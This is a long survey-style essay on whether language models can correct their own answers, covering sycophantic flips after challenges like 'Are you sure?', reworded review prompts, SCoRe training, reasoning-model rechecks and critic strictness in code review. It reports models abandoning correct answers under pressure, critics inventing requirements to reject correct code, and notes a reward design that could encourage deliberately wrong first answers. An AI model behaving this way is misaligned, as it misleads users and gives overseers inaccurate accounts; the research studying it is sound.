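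The experiment lacks a control needed to support that conclusion. Both challenges come as a second message and end with "Think and answer again", so the resemblance could come from their shared format. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable comparison in its design, between a bare challenge and a neutral request for the final answer. The flip rates don't fully fit the conclusion either. GPT-4o flipped 5.3% of its right answers after "You are wrong", compared with 11.3% after "Are you sure?", and GPT-3.5 also flipped fewer after "You are wrong". o1-preview flipped more after "You are wrong", 24.3% compared with 13.2%.

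The researchers then measured how strongly each part of the conversation pulled on the final answer. They removed one piece of text at a time and recorded how much less likely the answer became:

contribution = log P(answer | whole prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the piece)

The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order but treats positive values as support. When a model dropped a right answer, the review request was most often the largest contributor. When it kept the answer, the question mattered more, and the model's own first answer was never the largest contributor. Zhang and colleagues link this to recency bias, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes last in the prompt.

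The method partly guarantees this result. Without the request, the model would have little reason to abandon its first answer, so removing the request is bound to make the new answer less likely. The measurement confirms that the request triggers flips, but it can't distinguish the effect of implied doubt from that of recency.

### Failures on longer tasks

The same study tested three GPT models on longer tasks, where the model writes a critique and then starts the task again. The worst results came from 134 simulated household chores. GPT-4o completed 47 chores at first and 19 after review, while o1-mini completed 13 at first and failed 12 of those after review.

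Flip rates this high partly reflect the fresh start. But a fresh start alone should gain about as many successes as it loses, and o1-mini gained only one, so the review did harm.

Zhang and colleagues read the logs and sorted the failures into three patterns, which they named after human biases:

- Overthinking (17.6% of failures): the model deliberates at length and doesn't act. o1-mini wrote an average of 15.4 "think" steps in failed runs and 5.3 in successful ones.
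- Cognitive overload (33.3%): the history and the critique make the prompt so long that the model loses a detail, such as the exact form of a command. Prompts in these cases were four to six times as long as normal.
- Perfectionism (49.0%): the model tries to improve on a success and breaks it. In one case it had put two pillows on a sofa one at a time. On the second attempt it tried to carry both at once, which the simulation doesn't allow.

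These labels describe what went wrong but don't establish why, and some published cases involve no implied doubt. In another pillow run, the critique called the first attempt a success and recommended the same approach. The model then failed because it tried to pick up the second pillow without walking back to the armchair. In a reading task, the critique accepted "Lester" as correct but recommended a fuller answer, so the model gave the man's full name in reply to a question about his first name. In both cases, the pressure came from having to try again and preferably do better.

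### Repeating the question and retraining

If the request draws attention away from the question, repeating the question at the end should help. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on the yes/no questions, GPT-4o's flip rate fell from 11.3% to 6.0%, GPT-3.5's from 34.0% to 23.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 58.8% to 52.8%. All three still lost accuracy, though GPT-4o lost only half a percentage point. Repeating the question did not reliably help with other requests. When the user suggested a different answer, it raised GPT-3.5's flip rate from 26.4% to 36.7%.

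Their second remedy was fine-tuning. They took a few cases where a model had abandoned a right answer, rewrote the ending so that the model kept its answer, and trained the model on the result. Ten examples were enough for the GPT models, and four for Llama. Flips after "Are you sure?" fell to zero in all three models, and their answers after review were more accurate than their first answers. The researchers argue that flips come from a habit of changing answers when challenged, not from missing knowledge, because a handful of easy questions can't teach a model many facts.

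The result is strong evidence that models change answers on review out of habit, but the training also made them repair fewer of their errors. Assuming first-answer accuracy stayed the same, the repair rate fell from 29% to about 23% for GPT-4o, from 52% to about 6% for GPT-3.5, and from 68% to about 2% for Llama. The training examples showed only right answers being kept, and Llama learned to keep nearly every answer. Yang and colleagues had produced the opposite extreme by training a model only on corrections.

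Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a more balanced mix of synthetic conversations, half of which required the model to change its answer. Training on a single task raised the average accuracy loss from 9.5 points to at least 17. Training on three tasks plus general instructions reduced it to 3.8. Every version nearly stopped apologising, including those that lost more accuracy than before, so fewer apologies don't show that a model is better at keeping its correct answers.

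### Changing the request

Rewording the request takes fewer resources than retraining the model. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) give an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked where one can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field" from five options.

GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. It raised the irrelevant objection that snakes also live in other places, but still chose "field". It was then told to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, and it switched to "tropical forest".

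GPT-3.5 kept its answer, "field", when given a balanced request to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer and then to answer the original question. A plain "yes" would fully answer the first message, and the second doesn't imply that anyone has found a fault.

In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a third kind of request, which tells the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and update it otherwise. On the snake question, a very confident model would keep "field" and would not have to look for a fault, but the same instruction would also lead a model to keep a wrong answer if it was very confident in it.

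Each team compared its own wording with the leading request at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for Liu and colleagues and five for Li and colleagues.

| Model | First answer | Leading request | Alternative request | Alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% | Balanced (Liu and colleagues) |
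| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% | Balanced (Liu and colleagues) |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% | Balanced (Liu and colleagues) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% | Balanced (Liu and colleagues) |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | Confidence (Li and colleagues) |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | Confidence (Li and colleagues) |
| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | Confidence (Li and colleagues) |
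| Mistral-Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | Confidence (Li and colleagues) |

Rewording the request removed the average loss in every case, but most of the gains over the first answer were about a point or less. Liu and colleagues' counts for GPT-3.5 on 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions help to explain why. The leading request turned 149 right answers wrong and 32 wrong answers right. The balanced request removed the pressure to change, and GPT-3.5 was then fairly selective, changing 9.9% of its wrong answers and 1.2% of its right ones. But only 12 of the 29 wrong answers it changed became right, while 11 right answers became wrong, for a net gain of one question.

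The same counts can be used to test whether a leading request makes the model change answers regardless of whether they are correct. The leading request produced 184 more changes than the balanced request. Since 76% of the first answers were correct, about 140 of those extra changes would have replaced correct answers if they had fallen at random, and 138 did. This is perhaps the clearest evidence for the view, though it comes from one model on one benchmark.

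Pressure to change can also help. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 made 17 repairs and nine flips with the leading request, compared with four repairs and no flips with the balanced one. Some of the larger gains from balanced wording may also have little to do with judgement. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but its first answers scored well below those of the much smaller 3B model, which got 85.2%. That unexpected gap suggests a formatting problem like the one Chen and colleagues found.

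Li and colleagues found some evidence that a model's confidence is useful for deciding when it should revise. They ran GPT-3.5 repeatedly on 100 GSM8K questions and counted it as confident where its answers agreed. A leading request lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.4% on the 87 confident questions and raised it from 27.7% to 39.2% on the other 13. Asking the model to revise only when unsure should therefore prevent most of the damage and keep some of the benefit. The gain from such a request could also come partly from making the model more reluctant to change any answer, and the average accuracies can't separate the two effects.

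Liu and colleagues also argue that self-correction needs zero temperature. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 turned GPT-3.5's tiny gain under the balanced request into a loss of 1.9 points on the everyday-knowledge questions. They think this happens because GPT-3.5 gives its verdict before its reasons, so a randomly chosen "no" can sway everything after it. GPT-4 reasons first, and temperature made little difference to it. Wording mattered much more, since GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points under the leading request even at zero temperature. Zero temperature did not prevent the FlipFlop losses, and in a preprint of the yes/no study, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report large losses at the same setting.

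Huang and colleagues had already tried a more even-handed wording and still found losses. Zhang and colleagues repeated that test on the yes/no questions, telling models to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". All eight models lost accuracy, from 2.2 points for GPT-4o to 25.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.6 points, far more than the 1.6 it lost after "Are you sure?" But in the second message, Zhang and colleagues still told the models to improve their answers "based on the problems you found", the same instruction that had led to the change from "field" to "tropical forest". The results show that one balanced sentence is not enough to prevent losses, but they don't show how the models would have done with a fully balanced request.

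A request can also help by stating a standard. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used instructions that name a goal without implying a particular mistake, such as avoiding bias and stereotypes. Performance on six tasks, including removing toxic language, improved over several rounds and then levelled off. The study left out reasoning tasks, where a general goal gives the model little help in finding an error.

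### Pushback and newer models

Model makers have since tried to reduce sycophancy. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried a few questions by hand on a newer version of GPT-4o. It seemed more likely to keep its answers, but they did not rerun the full experiment. The more recent *Not One Belief* still finds that challenges without an argument make models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor simply asking again leads them to correct wrong ones.

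That study also separates the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of naming an alternative answer. On short factual questions, the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests the same distinction by comparing versions of an existing challenge with and without a named answer. Self-critique usually names no alternative, so experiments in which the user proposes a wrong answer probably overstate how much a plain review request pushes a model to change.

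In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a simulated user pushed back on reasoning models over eight turns. In the most common failure among strong reasoners, the model's written reasoning stayed correct and reached the right option, but the model then gave a wrong answer. Poor judgement is unlikely to explain this, since the model had worked out the right answer each time. The result shows that pressure alone can make these models abandon correct answers. It doesn't show how often ordinary self-critique does so, because sustained pushback from a user is much stronger pressure than a single request to review.

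## The view that self-correction works on checkable tasks and in models trained for it

Most of the experiments so far used general question sets and models with little or no training in reviewing their own answers. A more hopeful view is that these choices explain the failures, and that self-correction should work when an answer is much easier to check than to find, or when a model has been trained to correct its own mistakes.

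### Where checking is easier than solving

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. A SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible settings, but checking one setting takes a single pass through the list. A critic can therefore judge an answer without solving the problem again.

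*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* covers five models and six benchmarks: SAT; BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks; multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge; and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. For SAT and the games, the model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer in the second step. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a critique in the second step and a new answer in the third. It never received outside information about whether it was right.

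Self-correction raised the score in 31 of 35 pairings of model and test, counting BBEH's multiple-choice and open questions as separate tests, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. The table gives the results for SAT and HLE, with retention rates (k) and repair rates (r) calculated from the study's outcome counts. "Gemini Pro" refers to two models because Google withdrew the first partway through the study.

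| Model | SAT, before and after | SAT k | SAT r | HLE, before and after | HLE k | HLE r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 94% | 50% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 100% | 74% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 99% | 68% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 99% | 58% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 48% | 19% |
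| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 73% | 16% |

The SAT results are the strongest evidence for intrinsic self-correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 177 of its right answers and corrected 42 of its 57 wrong ones. It would have been very unlikely to do this if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Mistral Large nearly doubled its score and lost only five of its 81 right answers.

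Some of the gain may come from the wording of the prompts. In the first SAT prompt, the researchers asked for a setting that satisfies every clause. In the second, they told the model to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier and check the clauses one by one. They took care not to add facts or constraints, but they did add a procedure. Asking the model in the first prompt to do the same check before answering might have produced part of the gain, as happened when Huang and colleagues moved a missing instruction into the first prompt of a Self-Refine task.

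### How a net gain can hide wholesale replacement

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% (22 of 200 questions) to 13.5% (27 questions) after revision, even though the model discarded most of its correct first answers. It kept only five of them and changed the other 17 to wrong answers, while correcting 22 answers that had been wrong.

A model that ignored its first answers and started again could produce the same pattern. Haiku's final answer was right 23% of the time when its first answer had been right, and 12% of the time when its first answer had been wrong. Even a fresh attempt would show some gap, because a model is more likely to be right twice on an easy question than on a hard one. The repairs don't require any skill at finding errors either. On a question with nine options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option would be right 12.5% of the time,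 about the same as Haiku's 12%.

The score rose only because Haiku had so few right answers to lose. Its break-even accuracy was about 14%, just above where it started. A model that began at 50% with the same two rates would fall to about 18%, although k would probably be higher on questions the model found easier. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, where Haiku started at 35%, 26% of its answers changed between right and wrong, but it lost 13.25 points and gained 12.75, so its score fell by only half a point.

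In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. The researchers let models revise their clues but not their guesses. Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved slightly, so frequent revision is not always harmful. But a model that replaces nearly every clue can't be selecting the weak ones. The researchers regard this problem as specific to Haiku on Codenames, because Haiku revised only 2% of its Hangman moves and 30% of its Wordle guesses.

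Small changes in the game scores may mean little. Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its recorded revision rate was 0.0%, so something other than revision must have caused the fall.

### How much checkability explains

The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 BBEH tasks for how easy their answers are to check and how much reasoning they need. The average gain from self-correction had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Starting accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain (0.05), so it does not explain the pattern.

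| BBEH task | Ease of checking | Reasoning needed | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 62 | 89 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

Ease of checking is a useful but imperfect guide to which tasks gain. The task with the most checkable answers gained only three points, while zebra puzzles gained the most despite a below-average rating for checking. The correlations are also weaker for most individual models. For ease of checking, they range from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku, and only three of the five are statistically significant. Each BBEH task had only about 40 questions, so chance could easily move a single task's gain by several points.

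The main objection to the study is that it had no matched-compute baseline. Self-correction took two or three model calls per answer, while the baseline took one. The extra calls could have been used for fresh attempts and a majority vote among them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test such methods. The objection is serious on HLE, because revision there looks much like a fresh attempt.

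This argument is weaker on SAT. Fresh attempts alone would not have raised accuracy on average, so the improvement must also depend on choosing the better answer. Haiku solved 93.6% of the problems with self-correction, close to the 94.1% that two independent attempts and a perfect check would have solved. But people have the least need for intrinsic self-correction on SAT, where it works best, because a few lines of ordinary code can check the answers perfectly.

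### Training a model to correct itself

If models are poor at self-correction because they were never trained to do it, training should help. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now several generations old. Before this training, asking the model to review its work cut its accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark from 52.6% to 41.4%.

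The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They built one set of examples from the model's successful corrections, a method called STaR. They built another by pairing its wrong answers with right ones, which they called Pair-SFT. They then added examples in which a right answer stays the same. In the table, flips and repairs are shares of all problems.

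| Training | First answer | After revision | Flips | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| STaR, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

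At best, fine-tuning stopped self-correction from lowering accuracy and raised it by a point or two. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons. The first is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training examples and those the model makes later. With Pair-SFT, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then not change it. With the last version of Pair-SFT, the model didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones or correct any wrong ones.

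Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch by training the model on its own fresh attempts, with an automatic checker rewarding the right ones. It doesn't prevent collapse, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving its second answer or by getting the first one right and repeating it. When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

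Their method, SCoRe, makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages:

1. The model earns reward only for its second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't simply learn to answer better the first time, so it has to learn to make useful changes.
2. The model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α·(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. A repair therefore earns an extra α, a flip costs α, and there is no bonus if the answer stays right or stays wrong.

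With α above 1, the bonus could train the model to answer wrongly at first and then correct itself, because a repair earns a total reward of 1 + α while two right answers earn 2. The MATH results show no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

SCoRe mainly helped the model keep its right answers. The share it lost on review fell from 30% to 2.3%, while its repair rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. Its break-even accuracy therefore rose from about 24% to 86%. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision. Training the model only to answer well once did not make it good at reviewing. Its first-answer accuracy rose to 61.8%, but accuracy then fell to 59.4% on review.

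SCoRe also worked on programming. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of coding problems and tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the tests. Revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with a rise from 53.7% to 56.7% before training. Kumar and colleagues also made the equal-compute comparison missing from the SAT study. With 32 samples per MATH problem, using half for corrections raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points when all 32 were separate attempts.

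These results are good evidence that models can learn intrinsic self-correction, at least for one round. But the training requires a checker that can mark every attempt, although the model no longer needs it after training. So far the evidence comes from maths and code, where such checkers exist.

### Checks within a chain of thought

Reasoning models, which often check their own work unprompted, also learn from problems with checkable answers. But their training usually rewards only the final answer, and Kumar and colleagues found that such rewards mainly improve first answers. Kang and colleagues found the same when they compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. Better first answers added 4.6 points for the larger model and 7.7 for the smaller, while better checking after the first answer added 0.3 and 0.1.

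Training models to imitate corrections did not teach them to correct themselves either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning traces, varying the share that contained a genuine correction from none to all. That share had no consistent effect on how often the models corrected a wrong answer.

Kang and colleagues measured a small but consistent net gain from checking. Accuracy rose between the first and final answers in 35 of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark, stayed the same in two, and fell by at most 2.1 points in three.

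*Self-Verification Dilemma* also covers checks that models make before they reach an answer. The researchers used GPT-5 to label each step in traces from four reasoning models, and separated rechecks, which verify an earlier result, from rethinks, which change the approach. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of all reflective steps, and about 85% to 95% of them only confirmed the earlier result. The models also reflected most on the easiest benchmark, so the amount of checking a model does is a poor sign of how much checking the problem needs.

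The researchers tested how much the rechecks helped by interrupting each one with a sentence telling the model that no further checking was needed. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 2.5 points, depending on the model. When they instead skipped a recheck only if at least 80% of similar past ones had been unnecessary, average accuracy stayed within a point of normal. A minority of rechecks are therefore useful, and the results of similar past rechecks can help identify them.

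In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and searched more than a million traces for moments when a model abandoned one strategy for another. These shifts occurred in about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. This doesn't prove that the shifts lowered accuracy, since a model is more likely to change strategy on a problem it is already getting wrong.

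The same researchers got better results by measuring how uncertain the model was about its choice of words and asking it to reconsider only when uncertainty was high. This raised accuracy on the MATH problems by 8.4 points, though the second pass also used extra compute, which may account for some of the gain.

The kind of reflection may matter too. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, the reasoning model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers by checking after it had answered, and changed three right ones to wrong. The researchers then took 62 cases in which QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 had failed to correct itself, cut the trace off after the first wrong answer, and asked for a fuller review in which the models had to work out what had caused the error, consider alternatives and adjust their strategy. They fixed 43. But every case began with a wrong answer, so the experiment could not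 measure how many right answers the same instructions would have changed to wrong ones.

### How often longer reasoning loses a right answer

Estimates of how often reasoning models abandon a right answer while reasoning vary widely. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) made models answer after every line of their reasoning and counted a loss whenever an early answer was right and the final one was wrong. This happened on 22.1% of GPQA science questions with Qwen3 and 20.3% with InternS1. On a 2025 maths competition, the rate was 33.3% for both models.

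Some of these early answers must be lucky. A model that wavers between options for more than 100 lines will often land on the right one at some point, and only someone with the answer key would know to stop there. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but in their tests with images the loss rate was 24% on open questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. This suggests that luck doesn't explain all the losses, though the two groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty.

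They also used another model to classify the causes of 4,842 losses on questions with images. It attributed most of them to faulty logic or misread pictures, and few to arithmetic. In one case, the tested model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, even though its explanation was that herring would increase.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found far fewer losses. They sampled a small reasoning model's answer to the MATH problems every 512 tokens (word fragments) and took the first point at which it was right, whatever happened later. They let the model continue four times from each of these 379 points, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. Across their other models and settings, about 2% to 4% of reasoning traces held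 a right answer early and ended with a wrong one.

The gap between the two studies is hard to explain fully. Sampling every 512 tokens misses right answers that last only a few lines, but sampling twice as often raised the count only from five to seven in 240 traces. The models and questions also differ. The continuations are the better test of whether further reasoning does harm, because they start from the same right answer each time and don't depend on how one trace ended.

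Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy can appear to fall as reasoning gets longer. Models finish easy problems early, so the traces still running are increasingly on hard problems. When they followed the same unfinished traces from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for the small model and by 20 points for a larger one.

They then tried to make the small model abandon its right answers. At 90 points, they inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the correct answer was a different one. If they made the model answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time. If they let it keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. A reasoning model that can check its work can thus recover from the kind of unsupported doubt that led older models to abandon right answers.

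Models recover much less well from a wrong derivation than from a false correction. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took worked solutions to competition problems, changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it appeared in the working, and gave the result to each model as the start of its own reasoning. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the unaltered working to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. In the false-correction experiment, the model could return to its own sound reasoning. Here it had only working that led to the wrong number, as it would when reviewing its own flawed solution.

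## Whether critics are too strict or too lenient

Some models so far have looked too strict when critiquing their own work. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, discarded most of its correct answers to expert-level questions. Others have looked too lenient, such as the reasoning models whose checks nearly always confirmed the answer they already had. These results are compatible, because two critics with the same ability to judge answers can err in opposite directions.

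### Discrimination and threshold

A critic's errors depend on its discrimination, meaning how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, and on its threshold. The threshold is how sound an answer has to look before the critic accepts it, so a critic with a high threshold rejects answers it has only a little doubt about.

Suppose a critic scores every answer for how sound it looks. The scores of wrong answers form a bell curve, and those of right answers form another of the same width, centred one standard deviation higher. The curves overlap, so the critic makes mistakes wherever it sets the threshold for accepting an answer.

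| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low (centre of the wrong answers' curve) | 84% | 50% |
| Halfway between the centres | 69% | 31% |
| High (centre of the right answers' curve) | 50% | 16% |

The critic discriminates equally well in every row, scoring a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 76% of the time. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the critic has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which moves the curves apart.

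The best threshold depends on how many of the initial answers are right. If 80 answers in a hundred are right, the low threshold rejects 13 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The high threshold rejects 17 wrong answers but also 40 right ones. In the earlier example with this starting accuracy, revision helped only if the critic rejected wrong answers at more than eight times the rate of right ones. With these curves, a critic can reach that ratio only if it approves about seven out of eight wrong answers. A critic that approves nearly everything a strong model writes may therefore have a sensible threshold.

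Strictness is more useful when the model can retry a rejected step and check it again. For a simplified version of this process, *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) gives a formula for the expected number of attempts. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, and f and w are again the shares of right and wrong attempts that the critic rejects, then

attempts per step = 1 / (p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·(1 − w))

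With p at 80%, the low threshold in the table takes 1.3 attempts per step, and 87% of the accepted steps are right. The high threshold takes 2.3 attempts, and 93% are right. The paper concludes that false rejections are the worse error when compute is limited, but the stricter critic may be better when there is enough compute for the retries.

### Moving the threshold by instruction

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether scientific evidence supported a claim, and varied how strict the instructions were. The strict version told the model to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. The permissive version told it to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted it. Two other versions had the model list the parts of the claim first. As the prompts became stricter, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted fewer false claims but also fewer true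 ones, and its results fell along a single curve. Without any special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell near the strict end of the same curve.

The researchers' hardest false claims had an obvious part that was true and a less obvious part that was false. When the evidence was a chart, Claude accepted 53% of true claims and 17% of these false ones, while Gemini accepted 76% and 39%. If their scores are bell-shaped, Claude's ability to tell true claims from false ones was 77% and Gemini's was 75%, where 50% is guessing. The two models were about equally good judges, but Claude was stricter.

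Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that model families differ in their threshold for accepting a claim, not in underlying ability. That fits Claude and Gemini, but GPT-4o-mini is also worse at telling true claims from false ones. It accepted 67% of the true claims and 49% of the false ones, which puts its discrimination at only 62%.

None of the prompts improved both error rates. Training a small Qwen model on similar claims also made it reject more claims without improving its reasoning. In a small test, GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to hard science and maths questions. It did best under the strict instruction, but even then only 27% to 29% of its correct rejections identified the actual mistake.

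### Correct code judged faulty

Some of the clearest evidence that critics are too strict comes from code review. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. On HumanEval, GPT-4o recognised 52.4% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. That fell to 22.0% when it also had to explain its verdict, and to 11.0% when it had to explain any fault and fix it.

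This first study used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the longer prompts also helped the models catch more faults. The same researchers' follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), paired each correct program with a faulty version and tested five models. The table gives the HumanEval results. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs the model rejected, and the second is the share of faulty programs it accepted.

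| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix, rather than just a verdict, increased false rejections in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Asking for an explanation but no fix had less consistent effects, and it made Mistral more lenient on HumanEval.

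On MBPP, a larger set of simple programming tasks, the longest prompt raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 184 to 451 out of about 513 correct programs and cut its false acceptances from 19 to almost none. GPT-4o rejected about 14 more correct programs for every extra faulty one it caught. The bell-curve model predicts almost exactly this result if the threshold rises and discrimination stays the same.

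Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have led a model that followed this order to reject a program. More likely, asking for a fix implies that something is wrong, much as "find problems with your answer" does in self-critique.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by their stated reason. In 48%, the reason was a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would make the program fail. In another 14%, it was a made-up requirement. Few rejections were about style or speed.

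In the 2025 study, the researchers tried a prompt that had the model describe what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and compare the two. GPT-4o then recognised 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, a large increase. The test included no faulty programs, so a critic that approved everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore can't show whether the prompt improved GPT-4o's judgement or just made it more lenient.

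The false rejection rates also depend on the set-up. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26% in the second. The rates may also depend on who wrote the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that models are more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people. HumanEval's correct programs were written by people, so these figures may overstate how often a model rejects its own correct code.

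### Filtering security alerts

Security scanners search code for dangerous patterns and raise many false alarms, so developers have begun using language models to filter the alerts. When filtering alerts, the critic judges a claim that something is wrong with the code. A model that readily classifies code as dangerous will reject correct code but approve false alerts, so it can look too strict when reviewing code and too lenient when filtering alerts.

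*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested three models on 50 alerts from real Java projects, of which 31 were false alarms and 19 real flaws. Each model worked either from a single prompt or inside an agent program, such as OpenHands, Aider or SWE-agent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which leave out a few alerts for some set-ups.

| Model | Set-up | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
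|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | 25 of 28 (89%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Aider | 23 of 30 (77%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | Single prompt | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | OpenHands | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

GPT-5 with OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest rate in the study, but it dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek with OpenHands dismissed no real flaws but left most of the false alarms for people to review. Much of the difference between them could come from their thresholds for calling something a false alarm.

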